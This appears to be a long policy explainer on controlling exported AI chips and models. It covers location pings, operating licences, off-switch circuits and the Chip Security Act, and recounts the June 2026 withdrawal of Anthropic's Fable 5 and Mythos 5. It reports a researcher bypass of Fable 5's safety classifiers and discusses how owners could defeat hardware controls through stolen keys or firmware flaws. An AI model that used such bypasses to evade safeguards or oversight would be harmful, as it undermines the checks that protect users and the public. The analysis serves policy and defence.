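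IAPS would treat a missing or odd reply as a reason to investigate, and CSET would send inspectors to follow up. The pattern of missing replies should help them, because chips break a few at a time across many owners, whereas a smuggled shipment stops responding all at once or never responds. If the servers in the Super Micro case had needed to answer pings, thousands would have failed to appear in Southeast Asia within weeks, and the alleged dummies would have lacked the keys needed to respond. A legitimate data centre that stays offline could accept inspections instead. Neither pings nor inspections can show who is renting a chip.

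### Who should run the system, and what would it cost?

IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than the price of 40 H200s. That is plausible for the pings themselves, since a million chips each answering once a day would send the landmarks about 12 replies a second. The estimate probably doesn't cover tracking where each chip should be or sending people to investigate when one stops responding.

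CSET's later assessment is more cautious. CSET considers the cost feasible but non-trivial. It expects location verification to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

One limitation is poor accuracy. At best, a ping locates a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km), according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). IAPS had earlier put the best case at about 10 km. At CSET's figure, a ping can't reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the strait in Malaysia, or Hong Kong from Shenzhen. The second case matters less because American export rules restrict both cities.

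CSET recommends letting each responsible company choose its own form of location verification at first. After a testing period, BIS could require whichever methods worked best or leave the choice open. This would give companies time to find faults in the methods, but a dishonest company could pick the weakest one during the trial, so the early results might look better than they should.

CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be and reporting any that is somewhere else, however often it changes hands. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, then to a cloud company. If each of them answers only for its own sale, nobody may notice that the chip has been diverted. The responsible body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.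 Nvidia, for instance, might lose a customer every time it reported a diverted chip.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

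Using Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional until the company's announcement of 30 November 2026 about smaller foreign cloud companies, known as neoclouds. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and customers can use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would keep checking chips at customers' sites, and it is looking for a chief compliance officer to oversee export controls.

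Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, as Voltgrid News points out. The consequences of refusing matter most, because a company that planned to divert chips would have the strongest reason to refuse. The 100,000 GPUs already covered by the software probably belong mainly to owners with nothing to hide, since they installed it by choice. The requirement also applies only to cloud companies, so it would not have applied to the sham property company in the Florida case.

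The software also has technical limits. It relies on attestation, a device's signed statement of its identity and state, and Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports this only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. That excludes the H100 and H200, which Nvidia sold in huge numbers and smugglers have also trafficked. A well-resourced opponent could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. These faults are tolerable in a first system, but Fleet Intelligence falls well short of what CSET recommends, mainly because Nvidia and the chips' owners run it.

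### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could drop its requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department impose one on every company that exports advanced AI chips. Supporters of the act, including the Washington lobbying group FDD Action (2026), argue that BIS cannot otherwise keep up with smuggling on its present scale.

The bill has become looser over time. The original version of May 2025 called for location verification on the chips within 180 days. By August 2025, an amendment to the annual defence bill published by the House Rules Committee (2025) had set the deadline at one year and required each chip to have a security mechanism "that permits location verification". In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version by 42 votes to 0. It calls for a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been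 illegally diverted" to a country of concern, as far as practicable and with feasible techniques. The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment in June that kept this aim and the one-year deadline.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the March text of the act counts software, firmware, hardware or physical security as a "mechanism", including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department chooses which to require, and any one is enough, so it could satisfy the law with regular inventories and never ping a chip. The mechanism only has to detect whether a chip has moved, so the requirement does not oblige anyone to build a kill switch.

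Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The objection is sound, since advance notice weakens BIS's own checks in the same way.

Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, although Commerce could act sooner. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the department will have until December 2027. Smugglers would move another 140,000 chips by then at the rate Grunewald and Fist estimated for 2024. The requirement would then apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so a chip already running in a foreign data centre would not need a mechanism until a company re-exported or transferred it.

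Industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

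Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral, but Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes it easier to believe. The two accounts may also describe different things. Software can clearly report the location of a cooperative customer's chips, but nobody has yet shown publicly that it can catch a smuggler who is trying to fool it, so "untested" is a fair description of that use.

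China also objected when members of Congress moved in July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the defence bill, denouncing the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

According to Faisal, congressional leaders had not published the final text of the defence bill by 4 December 2026, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Early descriptions still mention inventory monitoring, so inspections or stocktakes probably remain an alternative to pings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measures, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A ping can usually identify the country. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before it could connect.

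## Could an exported AI chip be made to stop working without permission?

Under the licence Foster wants, a chip would need permission to run. Engineers understand how to build this, and a firmware update could probably add a basic version to many chips that companies have already sold. It is much harder to build a licence that withstands an owner with physical access to the chip and money to spend on defeating it.

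BIS prompted the main proposals in October 2023, when it asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models. It was tightening its chip controls at the time, and suggested that chips with such hardware might be exempt. In January 2024 *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed what it called operating licences. Ten days later a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described much the same idea under the name "offline licensing".

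### How an operating licence works

The designs differ in detail, but a typical one has five steps.

1. The chip keeps an allowance in protected memory. This can be a number of days or an amount of computation, and it falls as time passes or as the chip works.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip produces a long random number. The owner sends it to the licensor, which might be a regulator, a manufacturer or a group of governments.
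3. The licensor decides whether the owner may go on using the chip. If so, it signs a reply containing the random number and a new allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature with the licensor's public key, and checks that the number is the one it has just produced. If both are right, it adds the new allowance.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until a valid reply arrives.

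This reverses the ping, in which the chip signs and an outside server checks. The random number again stops the owner from reusing old replies, and here it also stops the owner from using one reply for many chips. The chip never has to be online, because the owner can carry the number and the reply on a memory stick.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler version without the random number. Each licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and grants an allowance, and the chip stores the highest serial number it has used. This design needs one fewer message, but it lets an owner stockpile licences in case the licensor stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more.

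His example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so it would use up the licence in just under a week. Counting cycles avoids the need for a reliable way to track the date inside a device that the owner can unplug. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the requirements for any rule based on dates.

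### A 90-day licence

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia starts up 1,000 H200s on 1 January with 90-day licences, which last until the end of March. The chips count days and retain their allowance when unplugged. On 1 February the owner secretly sells them, and by 10 February they are running in Shenzhen. On 20 February an inspector finds the racks empty.

The licensor refuses to renew but can't revoke the licences it has already issued, so the chips run at full speed until 31 March and the buyer in Shenzhen gets 50 days of use. In the RAND version described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each chip then falls to 1 percent of its performance, so all 1,000 together would do the work of ten at full speed.

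Without an inspection, the licensor would have no reason to refuse renewals, so the Malaysian owner could keep requesting them and pass the signed replies on to Shenzhen. An operating licence lets the licensor enforce a decision about a chip, but the licensor needs another source of facts to make that decision, such as an inspection or a location check.

An outage at the licensor can stop an honest owner's chips. If the owner requests a renewal on the last day of a licence and the licensor's servers are down for two days, all 1,000 chips stop working for two days. The licensor can prevent this by letting owners collect the next licence 30 days early, so that their chips keep running through a month-long outage. But a smuggler who took the chips on 2 March, the day after the owner collected the next licences, could then run them until 29 June. Zittrain's expiring tanks posed the same trade-off.

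In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip also forfeits the rest of its licence when it loses power. This would inconvenience an owner who shuts down a server to replace a fan, but it would be a bigger problem for a smuggler, who has to power chips off to ship them to Shenzhen. If each new licence had to be issued in response to a fresh random number from the chip, smuggled H200s would not work on arrival until the licensor approved them again. If licences could instead be stored in advance, the smuggler could restart the chips with a spare licence.

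### Refusing permission and sending a command

A smuggler can block a kill command by unplugging the network cable, but a chip with an expiring licence will still stop working when the licence runs out, a design engineers call "failing closed". Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chooses this kind of "deadman's switch" because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

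The licensor therefore does not need a connection to the chip when it refuses a license. However, a war, a cut cable or the licensor's bankruptcy would also stop honest owners' chips.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and that the paper does not advocate one. That is true, but a buyer may see little practical difference. If a country's chips had 90-day licences with expiry dates spread evenly, a supplier that refused all renewals would stop half of them within 45 days and the rest within 90. With daily licences, all of them would stop by the next day. Long licences would at least give the buyer time to negotiate, much as a stock of spare parts does.

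### Chips already sold, and Intel's paid features

Petrie's 2024 design needs chips that run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, block the installation of older versions, and have some memory that the owner cannot easily change. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 meets these requirements. Petrie guessed that developers could produce a trial version of the firmware in three months and a robust one in six, and that the update could reach chips within about a year. These figures are rough because the details of the chips' design are not public.

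Memory may limit the design. The most secure kind consists of tiny fuses that the chip can blow only once, and Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, 90-day licences need about 20 over five years, but daily ones need more than 1,800. Each restart would use another, unless the chip could safely store its remaining allowance.

Owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests that the government could require it, or make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and that manufacturers could tie it to the warranty. None of this would persuade smugglers to install it, so licensing almost certainly cannot control chips that have already reached China illegally.

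Locking parts of a processor with licences is an established technique. Intel says its On Demand service let customers turn on dormant features of its Xeon server processors with a one-time licence or by paying for metered use. The RAND paper cited the service as a commercially viable technique related to offline licensing. Intel has since apparently abandoned the service and archived its public code in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*. Customers had refused to pay extra for features already in the chips they had bought, according to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*.

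Intel's experience is therefore evidence that chip licensing can work technically, but it weakens the business case. Intel's licences also only added extra features, and the processor worked without them. An operating licence would control whether the chip worked at all, which would give the owner far more reason to dislike the licence and attack it.

### Limits on links, region locks and other designs

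The licence is one of several ways to limit a chip after export. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades, from currently deployable to speculative. The grades are based on published work, and the more cautious grade is used where sources disagree. The paper grades inspections, export controls and the closing of cloud accounts as currently deployable, but gives none of the designs in this table that grade.

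| Design | What it prevents | Could it use existing chips? | How long would it take? | Grade, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence in firmware | Long use of a smuggled chip | Yes, if the owner installs it | About a year (2024 estimate) | Near-term on commercial security features; needs research to resist a hostile owner |
| Fixed set | Joining many chips into a training cluster | Yes, with equipment around the chips | Soon with inspectors on site; probably years if built into chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
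| Region lock | Use in a forbidden area | Possibly, through firmware | No good estimate; needs both location checks and licences | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Off-switch circuits | Unlicensed use, even after some tampering | No | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread | Needs research |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Computation that breaks agreed rules | One version could | Under two years for that version; longer for strong physical security | Needs research |

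A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. Training a large model on many chips means combining the corrections that each chip calculates for the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one round of corrections from a chip is 200 gigabytes. Sending that out of the set would take 200 seconds at the limit of 1 gigabyte per second that BIS once floated, and a training run may need to do it every few seconds. Sending answers to users takes much less capacity, with 100,000 words a second using about a thousandth of the limit.

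Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest sets of about 128 chips and think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, provided that inspectors can enter and monitor the data centre. Without inspectors, the owner could rewire the network.

Newer training methods weaken this approach. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, were spread across several continents and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If each exchange took 200 seconds, they would spend less than a tenth of their time on it. It's unclear whether such methods can produce the most capable models, but a fixed set would now be more likely to slow a determined developer than to stop one. It would not hinder a smuggler who wants to run finished models.

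A region lock combines a licence with a location check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that shut down or limit themselves if they move to an unauthorised area. One way to do this would be to renew a chip's licence only if it answers a ping quickly enough. This would close the gap in the Malaysian example, since the chips in Shenzhen would fail their next check even if no inspector came. But it has the same weaknesses as the ping, with worse consequences for honest owners, because a slow reply could now shut down or limit the chip instead of only leading to questions.

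Petrie's off-switch design builds the licence check into thousands of small circuits on the chip. Each circuit, which he calls a security block, generates its own random numbers, checks its own licences and controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

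An attacker has to disable the 10,000 blocks one after another without damaging the logic beside them, whereas most attacks need only one weakness. Even if each attempt succeeded 99 percent of the time, about 100 blocks would still be locked, and each would cause errors in part of the chip's work.

This arithmetic assumes that the blocks fail independently. A mistake in the shared design, or a way to forge signatures, would compromise all of them at once. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip, including some that use no cryptography. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough to include protection against physical attacks. He may be right, but blocks four times as large would still take up only 2 percent of an H100's transistors.

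The larger drawback is that, by the estimates in the table, a programme started in 2027 would not have such chips in wide use until between 2032 and 2035.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass. The guarantee processor can produce signed evidence about the chip's work, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing the data. It can also enforce rules, for example by stopping the chip from joining a training run above an agreed size.

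The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which set out an early version of the idea, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently ruining the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. The second requirement makes the design useful for decades but also alarming to buyers, because others could later change the rules on devices they had already bought.

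Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The designers expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has yet shown how much a processor that handles all of a chip's traffic would slow the chip down.

### Could an owner strip the control out?

An owner can attack the firmware, the signing keys or the chip itself. Petrie compares his firmware licence with a limit that Nvidia put on some graphics cards in 2021 to make them less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. He expects a licence to be simpler than that limit, because it doesn't need to detect what kind of work the chip is doing.

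Within weeks of introducing the mining limit, Nvidia mistakenly released software that removed it from one model, and by May 2022 a mining company was offering a program that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Miners got around the limit partly by fooling its detection of mining, which would not work against a licence. But a mistaken release would be just as harmful to a licensing system. A chip can refuse firmware older than its current version, but if that version is flawed, the owner can keep it forever.

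Stealing the signing key would help a smuggler even more, because the smuggler could then issue unlimited licences. Such a theft is a realistic risk. In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and leaked two certificates that the company had used to sign Windows software, and criminals used them to disguise malware. Petrie recommends keeping keys in dedicated secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key can't unlock them all. In his off-switch design, the key that checks licences is part of the circuit, so nobody can swap it, but the manufacturer can't replace it if the signing key is stolen.

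Physical tampering is the hardest threat to rule out. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another, but according to the RAND paper, they do not protect the chip from someone with physical access to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the problem is especially severe when the control is on the AI chip, because improving security may then mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which goes against the maker's commercial interest.

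The usual reply, as with Zittrain's tanks, is that the lock does not have to be perfect. Ansari distinguishes between companies evading the rules, well-funded criminal groups, and states. Signed firmware should stop most of the companies. Criminal groups could physically attack some chips and states could attack any chip, but altering thousands one by one would be too expensive even for states. He therefore worries more about a state secretly changing the design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run.

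Whether this reply works depends on the cost of unlocking each chip. Petrie's main opponent is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Spending all of it on 10,000 chips would come to $100,000 each, nearly four times the price of an H200. Spread over the 140,000 chips that Grunewald and Fist estimated for 2024, it would come to about $7,000 each, which a smuggler could afford. Skilled work on each chip doesn't get much cheaper with volume, whereas a stolen key or a firmware flaw costs almost nothing to reuse. The off-switch circuits are therefore a good defence against attacks that need skilled work on every chip, but a poor one against stolen keys and firmware flaws.

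CNAS recommends introducing the features in stages, starting with firmware licences, then chips on which tampering leaves permanent traces, and eventually chips that resist tampering altogether. Traces help only where an inspector can look for them, so chips that rely on them suit a data centre in Malaysia much better than one in Shenzhen.

Supporters of these locks disagree about how far to trust them. Petrie suggested in 2024 that licences might let manufacturers sell to customers whom the export rules exclude, possibly including some in China. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would use the locks only for allies and neutral countries. Under rules that BIS has since repealed, companies in many countries could each import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech,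 proposed cutting this to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling, unless the chips had certified security features. He excluded China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the features. Burga's approach is safer because a mistake would expose a limited number of chips, whereas under Petrie's it could give a rival state a large, working fleet.

### One key for everyone's chips

Whoever holds the key that can stop a smuggler's chips could also stop a whole country's, for example by refusing renewals in a trade dispute. If the holder lost the key in a fire, nobody could renew any chip. Ansari considers this objection political and thinks better engineering cannot remove it. The international nuclear inspectorate, which people often propose as a model for AI, works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor.

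The main reply is to share the signing authority, so that a chip accepts a licence only if several parties have signed it. Petrie mentions two-thirds of a group of regulators, and CNAS suggests including companies as well as governments. Sharing the keys makes them harder to steal or abuse, but the number of signatures required affects thieves and honest buyers in opposite ways. With nine signatories, the choices look like this:

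| Signatures a licence needs | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that would stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to ten, one more than the number of signatories. A supplier worried about theft will want to require six or more signatures, while a buyer worried about a cut-off will want three. Neither will care much about the number if all nine signatories are close allies of the United States, because they might refuse together. To reassure a buyer in the Gulf, the group would have to include governments the buyer trusts, and Washington may suspect those same governments of tolerating smugglers.

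Buyers would also have to believe that the chip contains nothing except the agreed lock. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, with the device locking if the two disagreed. A secret flaw in one processor would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. The second processor might raise the extra cost from about 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. It would also let either bloc easily stop the chip by making its own processor disagree.

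The other proposed safeguard is to test finished devices at random. If inspectors took apart one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. The chance would fall to 10 percent if only 100 were altered, so small acts of sabotage would usually go undetected.

Ansari gives the lowest grade to shared control of training runs, the closest item in his taxonomy. Nobody has built a prototype, and supporters of the idea haven't decided who would choose the signatories or what a chip should do when one of them doesn't answer.

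## What happens when a supplier cuts off access to an AI model or cloud service?

A company that hosts an AI model already decides, request by request, whether a customer may use it, whereas engineers would have to add an operating licence to a chip to give its supplier similar control. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two newest models worldwide. Companies have also cut customers off on their own initiative, and many users have found replacements or ways to regain access.

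### Hosted models and released weights

When someone in Nairobi sends a question to a hosted model, the request goes to a data centre that belongs to the developer or its cloud partner. Software there checks the customer's account and the model requested. Filters may scan the request before it reaches the model, and the answer before it reaches the user. The supplier can refuse service at any of these points, so it can close one account, block a country's internet addresses, withdraw a model, or reject only certain kinds of request. It can also send the request to a weaker model, which is a form of remote degradation.

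Unlike inspectors of missiles or chips, the supplier of a model can also see what customers do with it. Business customers dislike this, so suppliers usually limit how long they keep the data. For Claude Fable 5, one of the models it had to withdraw, Anthropic insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs" with customers.

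The supplier knows much less about who is using the service. An account comes with an email address, a payment card and an IP address, none of which proves nationality. A company may have one account for 500 employees, or build the model into a product that thousands of strangers use.

A developer loses almost all of this control once it releases a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Eight H200s have enough memory to run it and would cost about $216,000 at $27,000 each. The developer can attach legal conditions and stop publishing improvements, but it can't find the copies or turn them off, so any control that works has to come before the release.

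### Eighteen days in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access for cyber defence through a programme called Project Glasswing. Foreign organisations were already waiting on the US government. In May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said Anthropic was willing to let British banks try Mythos but that the matter was "caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

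On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

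The next day, a paying customer in South Africa tried to run a test on Fable 5, a model they had used earlier that week, and got a message that it might not exist (khanmjk, 2026, *America Switched Off My AI*).

Anthropic's engineers were due at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter the next day. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department for its legal authority and its evidence. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued the government.

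On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone.

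SpaceX had used the same remedy in February, when it let only registered Starlink terminals work in Ukraine. A list of approved users is much more precise than a rule about nationality, but someone has to draw it up, and this one left out nearly every foreign customer.

Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned at first only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated over its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

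European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Anthropic cut off its customers by no longer answering their requests, much as SpaceX can stop serving a satellite terminal. It did not need a hidden feature because the customers never had a copy of the model.

### Was the danger real?

Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to a copy of the letter that Freifeld of Reuters saw. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Administration officials said Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously.

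Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same task. It also says every model it tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone can check it by downloading Kimi and repeating the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing to keep this ability from Chinese or Russian intelligence. That does not show that Fable 5 was harmless. The model had Mythos-level skills that its safeguards restricted, and officials could reasonably have worried that whoever found one gap in those safeguards would find a bigger one.

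Anthropic answered that worry by pointing to its "safety margin". Small AI systems called classifiers screen Fable 5's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably innocent. A minor bypass would unlock only something inside this margin, such as routine debugging. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities, but that someone probably would.

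The fix was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The dispute was over who could use the model, but it ended with a limit on what users in every country can ask it to do.

The government has published little of its reasoning. In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers from the same center tested its old and new safeguards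 and found them extraordinarily strong.

Some observers suspected that Commerce's order was retaliation for an earlier dispute. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce encouraged this suspicion by never explaining why it had singled out one company. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the order.

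### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. As legal grounds, he cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might go to military intelligence users in certain countries.

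Lawyers found the second ground a poor fit for an order covering all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm alert, calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern.

A more basic question is whether sending someone a model's answer counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country only if the exporter "releases" the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself. Fable users see its answers but not its weights or source code. Mayer Brown points out that BIS's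 earlier opinions on cloud computing also suggested that the agency lacked the power to restrict remote access, as did the Remote Access Security Act, which was then before Congress.

Commerce's best reply may be that a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to behave similarly, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay rejects this argument by analogy with finished software. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is reasonable, but distillation has become routine in a way that reconstructing source code has not. Even so, a rule against copying would sensibly limit the number of questions per customer, and would have little reason to stop a developer in Canada from asking ten.

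The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has another theory, that particular answers from a model could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and mentioned no such items. The Treasury's sanctions powers reach some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which could well include a model's answers.

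The procedure was also unusual. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency steps that the law sets for emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee that officials had not held an interagency review, and that the kind of letter the department used did not need one. The order ended a week after Legion sued, which probably removed the most pressing reason for a court to rule on any of these issues.

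### The earlier rule on exporting weights

The Biden administration had chosen to control model weights, which were easier to define. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, more than almost any model had used by then. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to much of the world, with exceptions for firms from close allies. Open-weight models were exempt, and customers abroad could still have used hosted models.

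That rule would have protected model weights, whose loss cannot be reversed. BIS abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply, saying it stifled innovation. So for most of June 2026, the government strictly controlled foreigners' use of Claude but had no general rule in force written for the export of weights.

The two controls also burden companies differently. A company sends weights abroad rarely and deliberately, perhaps to set up a new data centre, so it can apply for a licence first. Under the other control, Anthropic would have had to determine the nationality of the person behind every request.

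### What foreign users lost

Nobody has published a count of the people or firms affected by the shutdown. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few of them could have come to rely on it. They could still use Opus 4.8 or competitors' models. For 18 days, casual users had to use the second-best model instead of the best.

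Losing access hurt some businesses more than others. Legion told the court that it had lost the tool at the centre of its development work "instantaneously", and called the harm existential, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was asking for urgent help, so it had reason to describe the harm in strong terms. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, describes a less obvious problem. Many companies build a model into their sales systems or coding tools, sometimes with a setting that adopts the newest version automatically, so a company might have depended on Fable 5 without anyone deciding that it should.

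Mythos 5 had no close substitute for organisations that used it to defend their networks, since Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Axios reports that losing access weakened the cyber defences of American allies, but gives no figures. G7 leaders, meeting in France that week, discussed ways to give trusted allies access to advanced American models, according to teiss' *Anthropic's Mythos shutdown highlights growing role of AI export controls*. But approved users on 26 June were almost all American.

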